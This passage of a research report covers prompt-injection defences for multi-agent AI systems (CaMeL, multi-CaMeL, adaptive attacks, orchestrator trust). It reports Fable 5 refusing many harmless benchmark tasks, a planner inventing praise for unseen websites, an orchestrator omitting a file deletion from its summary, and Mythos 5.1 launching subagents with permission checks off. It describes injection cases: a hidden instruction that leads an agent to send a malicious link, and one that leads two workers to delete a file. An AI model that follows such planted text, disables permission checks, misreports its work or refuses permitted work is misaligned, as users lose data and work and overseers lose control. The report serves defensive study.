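Peters-Gill and colleagues measured the effect on ordinary work with the harmless tasks in MultiAgentDojo and with AssetOpsBench. In AssetOpsBench, an orchestrator and four workers handle industrial maintenance tasks, such as finding which sensors would reveal an overheating compressor. They excluded 29 AssetOpsBench tasks that were impossible because the required data did not exist, leaving 112. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed.

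| Model | AssetOpsBench: no CaMeL | CaMeL on each agent | Multi-CaMeL | MultiAgentDojo: no CaMeL | CaMeL on each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4 | 67.0 | 67.9 | 69.1 | 53.6 | 52.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5 | 82.1 | 79.5 | 86.6 | 73.2 | 66.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.2 | 64.3 | 48.2 | 78.4 | 38.1 | 24.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.9 | 55.4 | 50.9 | 76.3 | 42.3 | 26.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 64.3 | 20.5 | 26.8 | 27.8 | 13.4 | 7.2 |

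On AssetOpsBench, putting CaMeL on each agent lowered performance by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the same two drops were 13.4 and 0.85 points. Most of the loss therefore comes from CaMeL itself, and a team that has already accepted that loss would lose little more by separating the channels.

Peters-Gill and colleagues describe the additional loss as modest, but it was not modest for every model. GPT-4.1 lost another 16 points on AssetOpsBench and 13 on MultiAgentDojo, where the average additional loss was 8.7 points and GPT-5.5 lost another 7.2. The average on AssetOpsBench is small partly because Flash-Lite did 6.3 points better with multi-CaMeL than with CaMeL on each agent, a difference that could easily be chance.

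Fable 5's results on MultiAgentDojo are hard to interpret because it refused many harmless tasks, possibly because it recognised a benchmark designed around prompt injection. On the 45 tasks without refusals, it completed 91.1% without CaMeL and 84.4% with either version of it. This suggests that CaMeL reduces task completion much less than the full results indicate, although the sample is small and excludes more than half of the tasks.

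Most failures happened because an agent had to commit to a plan before seeing any data, so it could ask another worker for help only if its program already included that step. Some workers also returned data for the wrong machine or period when the right data was missing. The orchestrator's program, written before the reply arrived, continued as though the data were correct.

One published example suggests that the completion rates may overstate how well the system works. A user asked for feedback on two people's websites, one of which contained a hidden instruction to send a third person a malicious link. With CaMeL on each agent, the Gemini 2.5 Pro orchestrator pasted text from the websites into its instructions to the Slack agent, which sent the link. With multi-CaMeL, a similar attack failed, and the researchers describe the task as completed. But the planning model had written the feedback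 before any agent opened the websites, so its praise for their design and content was invented.

Adding data policies would probably reduce task completion further. These policies nearly halved the number of banking tasks that a single CaMeL agent completed in Garby and colleagues' tests. No one has published results on how they affect task completion in a hierarchy, where labels accumulate as data passes through more agents.

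### Peer-to-peer systems

The proof that multi-CaMeL works covers only trees, in which every agent except the orchestrator has one parent. Peters-Gill and colleagues think they could extend the proof to systems where several agents call the same worker, as long as the calls never form a loop. The worker would treat each new caller as the user in a fresh conversation and could not carry over any memory of earlier ones, because it might contain untrusted text.

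The researchers leave peer-to-peer systems as an open problem. These systems may have no single agent that represents the user and no fixed direction for instructions. Peers may also exchange information in loops or through shared memory, with no obvious point to separate instructions from data. As a general principle, the researchers propose that information should never become more trusted merely by passing from one agent to another, but they have not designed or tested a version for peers.

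Applying multi-CaMeL's rule directly would make many peer-to-peer systems much less useful. If a peer reads a web page and then asks another peer for help with what it found, the request depends on untrusted data, so the interpreter would have to refuse to treat it as an instruction. The peer could make only requests it had planned before reading the page. That would block the kind of spread seen in Prompt Infection, but it would restrict conversation between peers as much as limiting them to a fixed list of requests.

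A rule about messages would also miss other routes. The ADK agents influenced one another through GitHub comments, and the coding agents did so through settings files. To protect those systems, the labels would have to stay attached when one program writes the data to a website or a disk and another reads it back. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a broader approach called SafeFlow, which passes risk labels along a graph of tasks, messages, tool events and agents' states that does not have to be a tree.

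Labels are also only as reliable as whatever attaches them. In multi-CaMeL, an interpreter attaches them, and one developer can install it on every agent. Peers from different organisations would have to accept one another's labels or some other proof of permission. *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (2026) tested such proofs in simulated tasks. Software that checked every action could reject an invalid proof, but a compromised agent with the authority to sign could still approve a false claim that satisfied the policy.

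## How much protection comes from the model itself?

CaMeL and multi-CaMeL assume that hidden text can fool a model, and they give up a good deal of usefulness to limit the resulting damage. If training could make models ignore hidden text, much of that loss would be unnecessary. It would also matter less which agents can message which others, because an injection has to capture an agent before it can spread.

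Results from recent models give this view some support. On MultiAgentDojo, attacks never succeeded against GPT-5.5 and rarely did against Claude Fable 5, even with no added defence. Hagag and colleagues found that most of the differences between topologies seen with GPT-4o shrank with GPT-5.4. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on browser agents running Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, failed in all 129 test scenarios.

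### What the laboratories report

AI companies publish test results for a new model in a report called a system card. Anthropic's cards give the most detailed figures for prompt injection. The table shows results from three of its 2026 cards, as reported by VentureBeat and The Decoder. "Safeguards" are protections that Anthropic adds around the model in its products. Gray Swan is a security company with its own injection benchmark.

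| Model | Setting | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 (February) | Coding, no safeguards | 200 | 0% |
| Opus 4.6 | Operating a screen, no safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | Operating a screen, no safeguards | 200 | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.6 | Operating a screen, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.8 (May) | Browser, no safeguards | 1 | 31.5% |
| Opus 4.8 | Browser, with safeguards | 1 | 0.5% |
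| Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 5.5% |
| Opus 5 (July) | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 2.0% |

A model's resistance depends heavily on the setting. VentureBeat reports that Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in a restricted coding environment but was easy to hijack when it operated a screen. If one worker in a system writes code and another uses a browser, the browser worker could therefore be easier to hijack, even if both run on the same model.

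Much of the protection also comes from outside the model. Without safeguards, browser attacks succeeded 50.7% of the time against Sonnet 4.6 and 31.5% against Opus 4.8. Adding safeguards to Opus 4.8 cut its rate to 0.5%, a larger drop than the difference between the two models. With safeguards on and extended reasoning off, Opus 4.8 had already reached zero across 129 browser environments, so a zero for Opus 5 doesn't clearly show that the model itself is better. Opus 5's improvement on Gray Swan's benchmark is better evidence of that.

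General capability doesn't seem to explain that improvement. In June, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model as Fable 5, had the best result so far on the benchmark. Opus 5 then beat that result, although Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 rates it no more capable overall than Fable 5. Training to resist injection is a likely reason.

Anthropic's autumn system cards report further progress. The *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, reports that Mythos 5.1 was the company's most robust model yet on an external benchmark for indirect injection. The *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test. Anthropic released a newer model in November, and Mowshowitz (2026) reviews its system card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

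These results are difficult to compare with other companies' results. VentureBeat reports that OpenAI's April card for GPT-5.5 covered only known attacks on connectors, which link the model to outside services, and gave a robustness score instead of an attack success rate. Google's card for Gemini 3 gave only relative gains. Resisting known attacks is easier than resisting an attacker who can try new ones.

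### From one attempt to many

An attacker who fails once can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At the 0.5% success rate for Opus 4.8 with safeguards, the probability that at least one of 200 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%. Those attempts could be 200 hostile pages that one agent reads over several months, or four hostile pages read by each of 50 agents in an afternoon.

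The formula assumes that a failed attempt does not change the odds of the next one, which can be badly wrong. Attacks on Opus 4.6 had a 17.8% success rate per attempt, from which the formula predicts a 79% chance of success within eight attempts, but the measured rate took 200 attempts to reach 78.6%. Some scenarios were probably much harder than others, so repeated attempts at the hard ones kept failing. The formula can also underestimate the chance of success if the attacker learns from each failure.

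Independence is an especially doubtful assumption for agents that run on the same model. Suppose 50 such agents read the same hostile page, and each has a 0.5% chance of following its instructions. If their responses are independent, there is a 22% chance that at least one agent follows them, and when any do, it is usually only one. If they all respond identically, the chance of any compromise is only 0.5%, but all 50 agents would be compromised at once. The average number of compromised agents is 0.25 in both cases. Cutting off one compromised agent would contain most of the damage in the first case but almost none in the second.

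A published rate is therefore of little use unless readers know whether it counts attempts or scenarios. Digital Applied (2026), a marketing company's blog, cites Anthropic's figures for coding tasks in which attackers could adapt to the model and had 200 attempts per scenario. The attackers succeeded 0.41% of the time against Fable 5 and 2.09% against Opus 4.8. If the 0.41% is the share of scenarios in which any attempt succeeded, it already accounts for repeated attempts. If it is the share of individual attempts that succeeded, the formula gives a 56% chance of at least one success in 200 attempts.

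### Attackers who adapt

Most of the benchmarks described so far use a fixed set of attacks. *IterInject* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested four models with an automated attack that adapts after each failure. The attack drew on 27 strategies that Dziemian and colleagues had identified in entries to a large public red-teaming competition, in which outsiders try to break AI systems. The table gives results on 248 cases from the InjecAgent benchmark.

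| Model | Successes with the adaptive attack | Success rate with the benchmark's own attacks |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 86 | 0% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 150 | 2.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 162 | 3.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 237 | 3.2% |

The counts appear to include cases where an agent fetched private data but did not send it out. When Chen and colleagues counted only complete thefts and other harmful actions, the adaptive attack's success rate ranged from 33% on GLM-5.1 to 90% on DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

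These results suggest that the choice of model matters, because the most vulnerable model failed almost three times as often as the most resistant. But a model that scores near zero on a fixed test may still fail often when the attacker adapts. GLM-5.1 resisted all the benchmark's own attacks, yet failed in about a third of cases against an adaptive attacker. GPT-5.5's zero on MultiAgentDojo could also overstate its resistance, since nobody adapted those attacks either.

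Restricting the agent's tools worked better than relying on the model. On AgentDojo, the adaptive attack succeeded 47.8% of the time against DeepSeek-V4-Flash with no defence. With a filter that keeps untrusted content from influencing which tools the agent can call, the adaptive attack and two other kinds of attack each succeeded 0.4% of the time. Defences that only marked untrusted text or repeated the user's request lowered the adaptive attack's success rate to between 15% and 19%.

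### Messages from colleagues

All these tests measure how a model responds to a stranger's text when it arrives as tool output. Boundary laundering can make the same text reach a worker as a request from the orchestrator. The worker's main protection is then its willingness to refuse a harmful request from its user, which in this case is the orchestrator.

A model that resists injection better doesn't necessarily refuse malicious requests more often. Opus 5.5 matched or beat Opus 5 at resisting injection, but in tests of coding and computer use without safeguards, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model Anthropic evaluated. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.1 accepted claims of authorisation that it could not verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did. An injection that reaches a worker as "the manager has approved this" might exploit that tendency, although neither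 card's summary describes a test of this between agents.

An orchestrator can trust its workers too much as well. Mao and colleagues tested whether that trust depends on how the system labels each worker. The orchestrator saw a list of four workers but wasn't told which one had the risky goal. The list could show each worker's model, whether that model was a top or cheaper version, or whether it belonged to the orchestrator's own model family. The researchers could falsify these labels without changing the models themselves. The orchestrator could not edit files itself, so every change had to go through a worker it chose.

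The table compares true family labels with reversed ones, which present workers from the orchestrator's family as outsiders and vice versa. The figures cover eight orchestrators running in OpenCode, an open-source coding program.

| What happened | True labels | Reversed labels |
|---|---|---|
| The orchestrator obtained the risky response | 25.9% | 74.6% |
| The risky worker received part of the task | 62.3% | 77.7% |
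| The risky response became the main basis for the decision | 23.8% | 31.7% |
| The risky response determined what the system did | 18.1% | 25.3% |

False labels had the largest effect on which advice reached the orchestrator. They changed the system's actions much less, by about seven percentage points. Swapping the names of two models also affected the division of work, raising the share of tasks partly assigned to the risky worker from 64.2% to 79.1%.

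Some of these shifts may come from the workers' own behaviour, although Mao and colleagues attribute them to the labels alone. They used four line-ups of worker models and assigned only one to each combination of settings. In their published examples, the line-up changes along with the label.

In a further test with MiniMax-M3 as the orchestrator, final harm was slightly to moderately worse in all three programs when the workers' labels were verified as genuine. A verified label makes a worker more credible, but a genuine worker can still have a risky goal. Hiding the labels improved 20 of 24 measures, mostly those of how the orchestrator made decisions, but final harm still rose slightly in two of the three programs.

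### Two workers and one deleted file

In one of the study's clearest failures, the orchestrator saw no identities, so labels cannot explain what happened. A user asked for advice on Python programming from a local web page that contained a hidden instruction to delete a file. MiniMax-M3, the orchestrator, sent one worker to read the page and another to check the result. The first worker deleted the file and returned the advice. The second confirmed that the page's headings and topics were correct, then carried out the same instruction.

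The orchestrator accepted both workers' responses and left both in charge of the task. Its final answer summarised the page without mentioning the deletion, and nobody restored the file. Only one of the four workers had a risky goal, so at least one of the two that followed the instruction had been working for the user until it read the page. Both ran on the same model, MiniMax-M2.5, which may be why the checker repeated the mistake instead of catching it. The checker also had permission to delete files, which it did not need to compare a summary with a web page.

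Checking helped more when it came before any action. When all four workers had responded and some evidence contradicted the risky advice, the risk reached the final result in 13.4% of tasks where the orchestrator changed course before the first action, and in 56.5% where it changed course afterwards. Once a dangerous action was complete, the harm remained in 96.1% of cases.

The study offers some support for relying on better models. Within each model family, the stronger orchestrator had a lower final harm score than the cheaper one in all eight comparisons. Part of that advantage may come from better workers, since the worker line-up varied with the orchestrator. The surrounding software also limited what a good orchestrator could do. At least one safer response was visible to the orchestrator in 65.6% of tasks in OpenCode but only 20.0% in OpenClaw. The study included no Claude or Gemini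 models, so it leaves open whether the models with the lowest published injection rates would be better at judging when to trust their workers.

### The chance of a compromise and its reach

A more resistant model lowers the chance that hidden text captures an agent. Suppose the hiring system holds 10,000 applicants' records and reads one hostile record a day. If its model follows hostile text 10% of the time, the company can expect a theft about every ten days. At 0.1%, it can expect one about every 1,000 days, or nearly three years. But if the captured agent can read and send every record, each theft still exposes all 10,000 applicants.

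A model's resistance to injection can limit what a compromised agent gets other agents to do. If the email agent refuses a suspicious request, capturing the database agent is not enough to steal the records. This protection depends on how models treat messages from other agents, for which the evidence is weaker than for text from outside the system. It does not apply when one agent can both read the data and send it out.

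A system that mixes models may also be easier to compromise than its most resistant model. OMNI-LEAK showed this in a system where weaker workers read the data for a more resistant orchestrator. To estimate the chance of a compromise, a developer needs to know how often injections succeed against the model that reads outside content, measured in the setting where it does so.

Models can occasionally weaken permission limits as well. While monitoring its internal use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found cases of the model launching subagents with permission checks turned off. These and other attempts to get around controls made up less than 0.01% of monitored outputs, and the model was trying to finish the user's task, not pursuing a goal of its own. A captured agent with the same option could remove the limits on its workers, so software outside the model has to prevent it from changing that setting.
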